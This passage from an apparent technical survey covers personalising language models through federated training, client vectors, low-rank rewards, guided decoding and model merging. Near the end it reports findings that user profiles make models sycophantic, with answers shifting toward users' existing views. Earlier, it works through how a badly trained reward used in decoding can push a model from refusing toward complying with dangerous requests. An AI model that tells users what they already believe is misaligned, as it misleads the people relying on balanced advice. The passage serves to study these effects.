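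FedGD also led with two larger models, by 1.76 points with Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and by 0.88 points with Gemma (2 billion). Leads in all three comparisons make a small real advantage somewhat more plausible, but the comparisons are not independent if they share annotators and test pairs. Model size mattered far more, as moving from the smallest model to Gemma raised FedAvg's result by 8.5 points.

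The evidence for using a shared starting point at all is better. FedAvg beat training alone by 8.4 points and beat FedBiscuit's groups by 5.9. Both differences are more than three standard errors, although the slow averaging probably held FedBiscuit back here too.

More test data could settle the question about FedGD, though several training runs would also be needed. The annotators supplied an average of 4,250 comparisons each. Reserving about 275 from each annotator for testing would make a gap of 1.4 points equal to two standard errors, even without accounting for the overlap between the models' answers.

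Even then, these annotators may be the wrong people to test. They come from the same source as Wu and colleagues' summary data, whose labellers tried to reach a consensus. With Gemma, 240 steps of local training improved the FedAvg model by only 0.18 points, which suggests that there was little individual taste left to learn, or that this much training wasn't enough to learn it.

### What balancing does for minority clients

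For a client with unusual preferences, the averaged model's bias matters most when local training is short. With unequal groups and 400 rounds, the standard deviation of accuracy across clients after ten local steps was 5.2 points for FedAvg and 4.0 for FedGD. After 80 steps, the standard deviations were 3.4 and 3.9. Each client had only 50 test pairs, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.6 points if every client's true accuracy were about 93%. The spread after 80 steps is therefore no evidence that some clients were still worse off.

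Balanced sampling makes minority clients take part more often. If every group is represented equally, a client in a group of five takes part three times as often as one in a group of 15. It therefore uses more battery power and data traffic, and it sends more updates to the server, which can reveal private data. Giving every group equal weight also risks giving a very small group a lot of influence. A malicious client alone in one of four groups would control a quarter of the average.

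If all clients must instead use the same finished model, their preferences can be balanced by weighting groups during training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives each group a weight proportional to $e^{1-h}$, where $h$ measures how well the model has served that group so far. Two groups with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 would get weights of 43% and 57%. *APPA* (2026) also adapts the weights during training, with countries or demographic groups as clients. Such weights can stop a model from neglecting a minority, but if two groups want opposite answers, the weights only change how much the compromise favours each group.

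Averaging clients' reward models can also hide each one's strengths. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, therefore sends each response to the client reward model best suited to judge it. This worked better than averaging the reward models or picking one at random.

### When groups still help

A client that can't train should use a group model if a suitable one exists. A phone may not have the memory to train even a small language model, and a new client may have almost no pairs to train on. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, the group model had 92% accuracy before local training, compared with 50% for the single starting point.

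Choosing a group takes much less data than training a model. Suppose there are two groups with opposite tastes, and each group's model is right on 92% of its own clients' pairs and 8% of the other's. If a new client makes five comparisons and picks the model that agrees with most of them, the choice will be right more than 99% of the time. Real people's choices distinguish the groups less clearly. If the right model agrees with 60% of a client's choices and the wrong one with 40%, the client will pick the right group only 68% of the time after five comparisons, and will need about 40 to reach 90%.

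Grouping clients also reduces the number of models a provider has to store, test and update. A provider can practically run a full set of safety tests on four group models, but perhaps not on ten thousand personalised ones. FedLEASE's results suggest that when clients have different tasks, group adapters can outperform both a single shared adapter and separate adapters for each client.

A shared starting point suits clients better if they have at least a couple of hundred comparisons and enough computing power for a few dozen training steps. So far the evidence for it comes from reward models, which only have to rank two given answers. A language model that starts from a point where clients' opposing preferences have cancelled out would also have to learn to write in the client's style, which may take more than ten steps. Until then, the client would be using a model with no consistent style.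 A provider might therefore reasonably give new clients a group model first and switch them to a personalised one once they have supplied enough comparisons.

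## Describing each client by a small vector

A group model applies the whole group's preferences to each new client that joins. A provider can fit each client more closely, still without training a separate model for it, by giving one shared model a short vector $z$ as an extra input. This vector determines whose preferences the model applies. It may have only 32 numbers, far fewer than a LoRA adapter, so a handful of comparisons may be enough to estimate it.

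With so few numbers per client, there is little room for overfitting. It is harder to get the shared model to use the vector as intended. Training only optimises for accurate predictions, and a model can often make these while ignoring the vector or using it for something other than preferences.

### Estimating the vector from a client's choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, estimate the vector with a second network, the encoder. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), has four steps:

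1. A frozen language model turns both responses in each of the client's pairs into lists of numbers (embeddings).
2. The encoder processes each pair, and an attention layer combines the results into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every coordinate of $z$.
3. The method draws $z$ at random from this Gaussian distribution.
4. The reward model takes $z$ together with the embedding of a new response and outputs a score $r(x,y,z)$.

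Since $z$ enters the reward model alongside the response, the hospital's vector can raise the score of a short answer and the law firm's vector can lower it. The encoder and the reward model train together. For client $i$ with pairs $D_i$, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_i}\Big[\sum_{D_i} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

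where $q_i$ is the encoder's distribution for that client. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry fit. The second is a penalty for moving $q_i$ away from a fixed standard Gaussian, the prior. It keeps the clients' vectors in one region, so that a new client's vector probably falls where the reward model has had some training. (This $\beta$ is separate from the one in DPO.)

A new client answers a few questions, and the encoder computes the client's vector from the answers without further training. In their language tests, Poddar and colleagues used answers to two to eight questions from a fixed set. They simulated clients who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and kept only the pairs of responses on which the two types disagreed. With GPT-2, VPL ranked 74.8% of these pairs correctly, compared with 49.8% for a shared reward model. With four types of client, the figures were 61.5%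 and 53.5%.

VPL still beat the shared model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of a client's answers. When they reversed half, the answers contained no information and the two methods did equally well. The provider can also use the variance to choose questions, asking about the pairs that would reduce it most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many. All the clients were simulated, however, because no large set of realistic preferences from diverse users existed.

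Training a language model on these rewards is also difficult because comparisons don't fix a common scale across clients. One client's rewards might span 50 points and another's only two, and the first client would then dominate training. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw reward with the average probability that the response beats other responses, which lies between 0 and 1.

### When the vector stops carrying information

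Sometimes the encoder gives every client almost the same distribution, and the method turns back into a single shared reward model. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

Scarce data can cause it. In one dimension, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log\sigma^2 - 1)$. Suppose the encoder places hospitals at $\mu = 2$ and law firms at $\mu = -2$, both with $\sigma = 0.5$. With $\beta = 1$, each client's penalty is 2.3. If hospitals choose the short answer 90% of the time and law firms choose it 10% of the time, knowing the client's type reduces the loss by 0.37 per pair, and the total reduction exceeds the penalty after seven pairs. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the reduction is only 0.02 per pair, and it takes about 115 pairs to match the penalty. Clients with fewer pairs get a lower total loss when the encoder treats them all alike.

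But collapse also happens when the penalty is tiny. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained VPL with a penalty weight $\beta$ between 0.0000003 and 0.00003 and measured the share of the vector's coordinates that varied noticeably between clients. With four types of client, that share was zero for every $\beta$ and both sizes of Llama model, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a shared reward model.

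A penalty that small is unlikely to have outweighed the data. Kim and Kim suggest that the encoder learns unstable vectors from varied and ambiguous text, and that a powerful reward model can predict many labels from the prompt and responses alone. When the reward model doesn't use the vector, the data doesn't keep the clients' vectors apart, so even a tiny penalty pulls them together.

A vector that varies between clients may still be useless. With two types of client and the smaller Llama model, one setting left 88% of the coordinates active, but VPL's accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the shared model. That 0.1-point gain is far below Poddar and colleagues' 25-point gain on data with the same two types. A shared model can't exceed 50% accuracy when two equally common types disagree on every pair, so Kim and Kim's data probably included many pairs on which the types agreed. Real clients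 also agree on many pairs, which makes the vector easier to ignore.

To test for collapse, Kim and Kim reverse every choice a client made and run the encoder again. In a successful run the mean changed sign and the variance stayed the same, whereas in a collapsed run neither changed. They then built this into the training loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

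Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is 1 when reversing the choices leaves the mean unchanged and 0 when it reverses the mean. Together with a more flexible distribution for $z$ and a reward model that adjusts how much it relies on the vector, these terms prevented collapse in all the reported tests. The combination raised accuracy by about five points with four types of client and by about one point with two.

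### A prior built from other clients

Collapse should be a greater risk in federated training, where each client has few pairs and sees nobody else's. Koo, Kim and colleagues, in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, try to prevent it with a method called FedVPA-GP, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. Like FedBiscuit, it first trains a selector. One round goes like this:

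1. The server sends the participating clients the current selector and encoder, along with the means and variances of the vectors from the previous round's clients.
2. For each pair, the client subtracts the frozen language model's representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. The encoder turns this difference into a mean and variance for a 32-number vector.
3. The client trains the selector and encoder on its own pairs, using the loss below.
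4. It sends back the trained parameters with its average vector and variance. The server averages the parameters, sorts the clients' average vectors into groups of equal size and assigns each group a prototype, a target vector that also changes during training.

The loss for client $i$ is

$$L_{\text{pairs}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q_i \,\Big\|\, \sum_j w_j\, q_j\Big) + \lambda\Big(\|z - p_{m(i)}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|PP^\top - I\|^2\Big)$$

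The KL term compares the client's distribution with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions. The client learns the weights $w_j$ itself and doesn't share them. In the earlier example, a hospital's penalty under the standard Gaussian was 2.3. If half the weight in the mixture goes to hospitals with the same distribution, the penalty falls to about 0.7, and if all the weight does, the penalty is zero. A client can therefore differ from the average and still have a small penalty if some other clients resemble it.

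The last part of the loss pulls the client's vector towards its group's prototype $p_{m(i)}$. The rows of $P$ are the prototypes, and the term with $PP^\top$ is zero when they all have length one and are at right angles, like $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In the experiments $\beta$ was 0.01 and $\lambda$ was 1, so the pull towards the prototypes had much more weight than the mixture.

The server then uses the selector's labels to train a language model with DPO, again as in FedBiscuit, except that both the selector and the language model receive the client's vector. This stage does not use the clients' own labels.

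### Results with 10 to 100 clients

Koo and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants. Half the clients had only helpfulness pairs and the other half only harmlessness pairs. An OpenAI model compared each trained model's responses with those of the untrained model. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model won, with helpfulness before the slash and harmlessness after it. FedVPL is a simple federated version of VPL with the standard Gaussian prior and no prototypes.

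| Model and method | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B, federated DPO | 48.1 / 77.3 | 43.1 / 69.2 | 41.5 / 67.2 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B, FedBiscuit | 48.9 / 75.1 | 44.2 / 71.5 | 42.3 / 69.4 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B, FedVPL | 62.2 / 84.6 | 54.2 / 78.1 | 53.1 / 77.3 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B, FedVPA-GP | 66.5 / 89.2 | 58.3 / 84.1 | 55.2 / 82.3 |
| Gemma-2B, federated DPO | 52.3 / 83.1 | 44.2 / 78.5 | 41.2 / 75.3 |
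| Gemma-2B, FedBiscuit | 51.7 / 82.5 | 46.2 / 78.1 | 43.4 / 76.1 |
| Gemma-2B, FedVPL | 66.8 / 89.2 | 56.4 / 84.3 | 53.3 / 80.4 |
| Gemma-2B, FedVPA-GP | 73.2 / 96.3 | 64.5 / 95.1 | 60.2 / 92.5 |

FedVPA-GP won more often than the other methods in every column. It is less clear whether it handles scarce data better. As the number of clients rose, its lead over FedVPL in harmlessness grew from 7 to 12 points with Gemma, but its lead in helpfulness shrank from 4 points to 2 with Qwen.

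FedVPL and FedVPA-GP differed most clearly on new clients. Koo and colleagues trained on ten clients and kept another ten for testing, and the encoder estimated the new clients' vectors from their pairs without further training. FedVPL's win rate for helpfulness fell from 56.23% for the training clients to 49.25% for the new ones, while FedVPA-GP's fell from 65.28% to 63.16%. For harmlessness, FedVPL's win rate fell from 83.82% to 75.21%, below FedBiscuit's 78.42%, and FedVPA-GP's fell from 94.25% to 91.23%.

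Small differences between these figures may be due to chance. The settings allowed up to 30 responses per evaluation, and with 30 responses a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about nine points. The reported standard deviations are only one to three points, so the main results presumably average over many evaluations.

### Preferences or types of prompt

Koo and colleagues used two prototypes because they had created two groups of clients. A provider with real clients wouldn't know how many groups there were, and if it chose too few prototypes, clients with different preferences would share one. Requiring groups of equal size could cause a similar problem, since eight helpfulness clients and two harmlessness clients can't be divided equally without mixing the two kinds. Yet FedVPA-GP did well with such an uneven mix of clients, with win rates of 68.3% and 87.2%, so assigning clients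 to the correct prototypes may not affect the result much.

A more basic problem is that the clients never had to disagree about the same pair. The harmlessness pairs mostly come from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and the helpfulness pairs come from more ordinary requests. One model could satisfy both groups by answering ordinary requests fully and refusing dangerous ones. The encoder could also separate the groups just by recognising the type of conversation, which would produce the same well-separated vectors that Koo and colleagues' plots show.

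Kim and Kim's reversal test could help distinguish these explanations. If reversing all of a harmlessness client's choices hardly moved its vector, the vector would mostly describe the subject matter. Giving both groups the same pairs with opposite labels would be an even better test.

The selector's formula also makes it hard to see how the vector could express opposite preferences. It adds a correction $f(z)$ to the scores for choosing response A and response B, but this correction doesn't depend on what the responses contain. Suppose the selector favours the short answer by 2 and a client's vector shifts the scores by 3 towards response A. The selector then picks the short answer by a margin of 5 when that answer is A, but picks the long one by a margin of 1 when the short answer is B. It therefore picks whichever response comes first, and no value of the vector would make it consistently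 prefer long answers.

Another risk is that the vector $z$ contains the label the selector has to predict, because in training the encoder computes $z$ from the same pair. For Qwen, Koo and colleagues also hid the selector's scores half the time to force it to rely on $z$. A description of the client alone couldn't predict whether A or B won without the responses, so when the scores were hidden, $z$ could only help by carrying information about that pair. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) avoids this by splitting each client's pairs into one set for inferring preferences and another for predicting choices.

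FedVPL's results raise the same doubt. Koo and colleagues report that its vectors collapsed, yet it beat FedBiscuit by 13 points in helpfulness with ten clients and Qwen. Fully collapsed vectors can't personalise anything, so either the collapse was partial or much of the gain came from another difference between the methods. The win rates may be sound, but they don't show that the vectors represent the clients' preferences.

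Sharing the vectors also reduces privacy. The mean and variance take up only 256 bytes, but they are designed to summarise what a client prefers, and the server passes them on to other clients.

### Weighted sums of shared rewards

A provider can avoid the encoder by fitting the client's vector directly. Low-rank reward methods do this by scoring a response as a weighted sum of a few shared rewards:

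$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{ik}\, R_k(x,y)$$

The shared rewards $R_k$ are trained on all clients' pairs, and only the weights $w_{i1},\dots,w_{iB}$ are specific to client $i$. This has the same form as Park and colleagues' shared features and private weights. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues get the shared rewards by replacing the single-score final layer of an existing reward model with a layer that outputs $B$ scores. Each client's weights must be non-negative and sum to one.

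Suppose there are two shared rewards, brevity and completeness. A short answer scores 3 for brevity and 1 for completeness, and a long answer scores 1 and 4. If a client gives brevity a weight of $w$ and completeness $1-w$, the short answer's margin is

$$2w - 3(1-w) = 5w - 3$$

A hospital with $w = 0.9$ has a margin of +1.5, so it chooses the short answer 82% of the time. A law firm with $w = 0.2$ has a margin of −2, so it chooses the short answer 12% of the time.

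A new clinic keeps the shared rewards fixed and fits only $w$. If it chooses the short answer here, its $w$ is probably above 0.6. Suppose that in a second pair the shorter answer is 1 point better for brevity and 4 points worse for completeness. The margin is $5w - 4$, so if the clinic chooses the longer answer, its $w$ is probably below 0.8. Real choices are noisy, so the clinic needs several comparisons of each kind, but far fewer than it would need to train an adapter.

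PAL, another method in this family, represents a client by an ideal point, a mixture of a few prototype points. In one version, a response scores well if it lies close to the client's ideal point. This suits a client who wants medium-length answers, whereas a reward that keeps rising as answers get shorter favours an empty answer, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) adds a learned starting point for the weights. In training, the method adjusts these starting weights for each client using a few of its pairs, then updates the starting weights and the shared rewards so that the adjusted weights do better on the client's other pairs. A new client therefore starts with weights that a few comparisons can easily improve.

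### How many pairs a new client needs

Bose and colleagues compared these methods on clients who took no part in training. The table shows the percentage of these clients' new pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Dataset | Pairs per new client | One shared reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM, most diverse clients | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
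| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The setup of the Personal-LLM experiment favours LoRe. Bose and colleagues simulated each client as a mixture of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that summed to one, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The other two datasets contain real people's choices. On one of them, Reddit summaries, LoRe's gain over a shared reward was 2.4 points.

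The strongest evidence for LoRe comes from PRISM, which contains conversations between people from 75 countries and 21 language models. LoRe gained ten points there with about four pairs per new client. So few pairs can't determine many weights, and some of the gain may arise because LoRe's shared rewards are better on average than the single reward. Giving every client the same average weights would show how much. But LoRe's accuracy for new clients rose steadily as they supplied more pairs, so part of the gain must come from fitting the individual client.

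VPL and PAL improved little with more pairs because their vectors hardly changed. On PRISM, PAL was nearly as accurate as LoRe for clients in the training data (70.8% against 71.0%), but its accuracy fell to 59.0% for new clients. A method that describes its training clients well may therefore still describe new clients poorly.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents PReF, which also uses a factored reward and gave similar results. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF improved on a single shared reward by 10–15% in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses. Training a separate reward model for each user did poorly with so few answers. Using PReF's rewards to guide the choice of responses raised the win rate by around 10% on PRISM and by over 25% on a second dataset.

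When the shared rewards suit the client, between four and 50 pairs can be enough for a measurable gain. Group preference optimisation's result with 30 pairs from simulated users falls in this range. These numbers don't include the pairs used to train the shared part of the model.

### Clients outside the learned space

More pairs stop helping when a client's preferences aren't a mixture of the shared rewards. Suppose a children's clinic cares mostly about a gentle tone. If two answers are equally brief and complete, the two-reward model scores them equally whatever $w$ is, so it predicts the clinic's choice no better than chance. An encoder has the same weakness. It learned to represent only the differences among its training clients, so it may give an unusual client a vector close to that of a familiar type.

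The restriction on LoRe's weights also excludes other clients. A client that dislikes brevity in itself would need a negative weight on brevity, which LoRe doesn't allow. When two answers are equally complete, every permitted weight scores the shorter one at least as high, so the model can at best rate them equally. The weights also can't grow to represent a client with unusually firm preferences. In the two-reward example, if two answers differ only in brevity, by 2, the margin is at most 2. The model then predicts at most an 88% chance that the client chooses the shorter answer, even if the client always does.

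A provider can look for such clients by holding back some of each client's comparison pairs. If the personalised reward ranks these pairs no better than the shared reward does, and further comparisons don't help, the client may need an additional shared reward or a private adapter. A single poor score on 20 held-back pairs isn't enough evidence.

Removing the restriction on the weights would let the model represent more clients but also remove a useful safeguard. If every shared reward scores a refusal above a harmful answer, any mixture with non-negative weights that sum to one does too. The provider can therefore check this ranking for the $B$ shared rewards instead of for every client's mixture. With negative weights, a client's mixture could reverse the ranking even if every shared reward passes the check. The provider still has to test the answers a language model writes when guided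 by these rewards, because the safeguard covers only the rewards themselves.

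## Personalising without retraining: context, guided decoding and model merging

A client vector works only with a model trained to use it. A provider with an ordinary finished assistant can adapt it to a new client in other ways, without a training run for that client. It can describe the client in the prompt, let a reward model influence each word as the assistant writes (guided decoding), or mix several models trained in advance for different objectives (merging). The provider controls the text included in the prompt, how much the client's reward counts in guided decoding, and the mixing proportions in merging.

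Several recent tests show that prompts and guided decoding can change an assistant's abilities, even though they leave its weights unchanged.

### Profiles and memories in the prompt

A hospital might tell the provider in a profile that its readers are clinicians who want short answers, and the provider would add this profile to every question. Many assistants also keep memories of earlier conversations, usually too many to include with each question. A memory system therefore converts the memories and the new question into embeddings and adds only the few memories whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

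According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all use memories that persist between conversations. Gemini Enterprise, Google's version for businesses, combines user profiles, saved memories and connected data sources, and has controls for administrators.

Adding more text to the prompt doesn't always make an answer fit the client better. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested fourteen models on factual questions accompanied by a user's preferences. When the prompt contained one relevant preference, most models failed to follow it in at most 10% of cases. When it also listed irrelevant preferences, such as a vegan diet for a question about a technical term, the models ignored the relevant one much more often.

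Changes to a prompt take effect at once. Deleting a profile also restores the original assistant exactly, whereas a provider that has fine-tuned a model must keep the old weights to be sure of recovering the original.

### Weighing the client's reward at each word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reward-guided decoding, a reward model scores the possible next tokens for the client, and these scores change the assistant's probabilities. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule as

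$$p(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x, y_{1:t-1})\; \exp\big(w\, r(x, y_{1:t})\big)$$

Here $y_{1:t-1}$ is the answer so far, $r$ is the client's reward for the answer including the new token, and $w$ sets how much that reward counts.

This has the same form as the best model under a KL penalty, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$, so the earlier calculation for long and short replies applies here too. If the assistant has a 0.2 probability of stopping after it states the dose, and the hospital's reward is 1 higher for stopping, then $w = 1$ raises that probability to 0.40. Setting $w = 3$ raises it to 0.83.

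Because the rule applies to single tokens, the reward model has to score unfinished answers. A model trained only on complete answers may inaccurately score a fragment such as "The patient should", which could still become a short or long reply.

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model for this purpose. It scores each token by the ratio of its probability under a preference-trained model to its probability under that model's reference. The theory behind DPO implies that this ratio can account for how the answer is likely to end. The client's weights come from a written description of the preference, so a new client needs no comparisons. At each step, PAD picks the token with the highest combined score from the assistant's ten most likely tokens.

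Chen and colleagues applied PAD to Llama-3-8B and asked GPT-4 to compare PAD's answers with those of the unguided model. PAD won 84% of the comparisons when it targeted one quality at a time (helpfulness, harmlessness or humour) and 78% when it targeted all three. Asking for the qualities in the prompt instead won 78% for one quality and 76% for all three. On a second set of prompts, PAD won 80% and 69% respectively, compared with 75% and 60% for prompting.

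On the second set, when PAD aimed for all three qualities, it won 88% of the comparisons for humour but only 43% of those for helpfulness, a loss the averages don't show. Giving the reward more weight improved the scores up to a point, after which helpfulness and harmlessness fell, even though the assistant's parameters never changed.

For example, suppose the assistant begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99.9% of the time, and a badly trained client reward is 3 higher for complying than for refusing. Under the formula, the probability of complying rises from 0.1% to about 2% with $w = 1$, and to 89% with $w = 3$. Considering only the ten most likely tokens gives some protection, but an unsafe opening may well be among them.

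Guided decoding also shifts computation from training to use. PAD took two to three times as long to generate an answer and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory. For a client that asks many questions, training an adapter once could take less computation overall.

Some newer methods combine guided decoding with training. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) trains a small adapter for each user and rewards each token according to how much more likely the adapted model is to generate it than the original model. *CARD* (2026) trains adapters for clusters of users and adds guided decoding.

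### Mixing models trained for different objectives

A provider can also train a small library of models, one for each objective, and mix their parameters for each client. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, built on earlier work that merged models trained for different rewards, and applied the idea to conflicting personal preferences. If $\theta_k$ holds the parameters of the model trained for preference $k$, the client's model is

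$$\theta = \sum_{k} w_k\, \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

For example, two models might start from the same parameters. Training one for brevity changes the first parameter by +0.6 and leaves the second alone, while training the other for expert-level answers changes only the second, by +0.4. A hospital that cares mostly about brevity might average them with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, giving a model whose parameters change by +0.45 and +0.1. Each change is smaller than in the model trained for that preference alone. Averaging the brevity model equally with one whose first parameter had changed by −0.6 would cancel the change.

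Real networks are not linear, so a quarter of the change in parameters doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the change in behaviour. Developers have to test a mixture to find out whether it works.

Jang and colleagues tested six preferences in three opposed pairs: elementary or PhD-level, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained Tulu-7B, a small open model, separately for each preference, using GPT-4's choices as labels. Merging three of the six models, one from each pair, gave any of the eight possible combinations. With ten opposed pairs, 20 models would be enough for 1,024 combinations.

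The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, excluding ties. The judges compared two answers on one preference at a time, and an answer won overall if it won on more of the three preferences than it lost.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary preference training | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 51.7 | 44.7 |
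| Imitating the preferred answers | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 ranked merging first, but human judges preferred the model trained on all eight combinations. Both evaluations used only 50 prompts. Jang and colleagues had also used these prompts to decide when to stop training, which probably favours the trained methods over prompting.

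### Finding the mixing weights

Few clients could say that they want 75% brevity and 25% expertise. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, infer the weights from a client's choices instead. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, works as follows:

1. The provider trains one adapter for each of several standard quality measures. The libraries had 29 adapters for summarising X-ray reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories.
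2. The client compares pairs of answers, and the method records how the two answers in each pair differ on every measure.
3. It starts from the belief that all the measures matter equally, then updates this belief with a Bradley-Terry model of the client's choices.
4. The average weights under the updated belief become the mixing weights.

A client that has made no comparisons gets an equal mixture. After 100 comparisons from each simulated client, the merged model won these percentages of comparisons against the alternatives:

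| Alternative | X-ray summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of all adapters | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Original model | 76.8 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Inferred principles in the prompt | 63.9 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| Mixing weights fitted without a prior belief | 28.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| DPO training for each client | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

The merged model looks best against an equal mixture, but that comparison is the least useful because no client would choose to give 29 objectives equal weight. A stronger baseline was the original model, prompted with a list of the client's apparent principles that another language model had inferred from the same 100 choices. This baseline needs no library of adapters, yet the merged model did no better than it for captions and only slightly better for stories.

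DPO on each client's own 100 comparisons usually did better than merging, which is surprising because merging has fewer numbers to fit and should do better when data is scarce. With 500 comparisons, merging's win rate against DPO was 57.6% for X-ray summaries, 49.0% for stories and still only 16.0% for captions. Merging may do poorly with few comparisons partly because the prior belief keeps the weights too close to equal. Weights fitted without it produced better answers in all three tasks, although they varied more between samples of comparisons. Shen and colleagues also average the two matrices of each LoRA adapter separately, which introduces the mismatch that affects federated averaging.

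Language models simulated the clients in these tests, and the same model supplied a client's comparisons and judged the results. Real people would be less consistent. The main experiments didn't test safety or general ability, so they can't show whether merging avoided the damage that DPO can cause.

### Correct answers that a preference breaks

Jang and colleagues' experiment provided evidence that a prompt can reduce general ability. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of the requested style, the merged models did about as well as the original, but the prompted model, which differed from the original only in its prompt, did markedly worse.

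Okite and colleagues measured the effect on correctness with PERG, a benchmark of 7,200 examples built on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, common misconceptions and common sense. The correct answer never depends on who is asking. Their main measure is the breakage rate:

$$\text{breakage} = \frac{\text{questions right without the preference but wrong with it}}{\text{questions right without the preference}}$$

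The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. Larger models in the same family were generally more reliable.

Breakage overstates the net loss because it ignores questions that become right. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a preference breaks four of those answers and fixes three others, the breakage rate is 5% but accuracy falls by only one point. Some of the breakage also comes from answer format, because Okite and colleagues looked for the letter of the chosen option, and answers written to suit a preference were less likely to include one.

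Still, some preferences interfered with the reasoning. A request for conciseness could make the model omit steps that a difficult question needed, as in the hospital's dosage calculation. On short questions about misconceptions, however, requests for background or practical examples caused more errors than requests for clarity. Asking the model to reason step by step, criticise its own answer or follow worked examples did not consistently help.

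To reduce this breakage, Pref-Aligner first has the model answer the question without seeing the preference. A second step then edits the answer to suit the client, but only if necessary. For the hospital, the model would write out the dosage calculation in full and then shorten the text around the result. With Llama-70B, breakage fell from 5.6% to 1.1% when the preference was relevant, and from 6.9% to 1.2% when the list of preferences also included irrelevant ones. Across four models, the share of answers that were either wrong or ignored the preference fell by 13% to 46%.

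Lightly editing each answer to suit the client requires a second call to the model. It also can't help when a preference should affect the content from the start. If a clinic treats only children, an answer about adult doses needs replacing, so a good system would have to recognise this kind of information and include it in the first call.

### Irrelevant details, fewer options and more agreement

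Multiple-choice tests can't detect changes in the advice a model gives. The framework in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, called PRISK, covers these with 3,000 manually checked test cases. The PRISK researchers ran 13 models under four conditions: with no personal context, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. They scored three things from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

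- **Avoiding irrelevant personalisation.** A judge model rates how far an answer keeps out personal details that have nothing to do with the question.
- **Recall of useful options.** For a request for advice, this is the share of the options useful to that person that the answer mentions.
- **Resistance to sycophancy.** A judge model compares the answer with a general one and rates how far it has shifted towards the user's views.

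These are the averages over the 13 models:

| Measure | No context | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personalisation | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Recall of useful options | 81.3 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 86.9 | 67.3 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

The paper reports average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are the differences in points between scores with no context and scores with both a profile and memories. They don't mean that models gave 46% or 62% fewer correct answers. On adapted questions about maths, common sense and academic subjects, a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%.

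Some of the falls were also hard to avoid, because a model that knows nothing about the user can't mention irrelevant personal details and so scores nearly 100 almost automatically. The loss of useful options is more informative, because that measure counts only options that would suit the user. A good profile should help a model find those options, yet with a profile the answers mentioned about half as many on average.

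Profiles had a larger effect than memories on all three measures. To test whether the content of the profiles caused the sycophancy, the researchers reversed a preference in the user's profile. The answer then switched sides in 94.8% of cases. A client that asks for a balanced opinion may therefore get an answer that favours the view it already holds.

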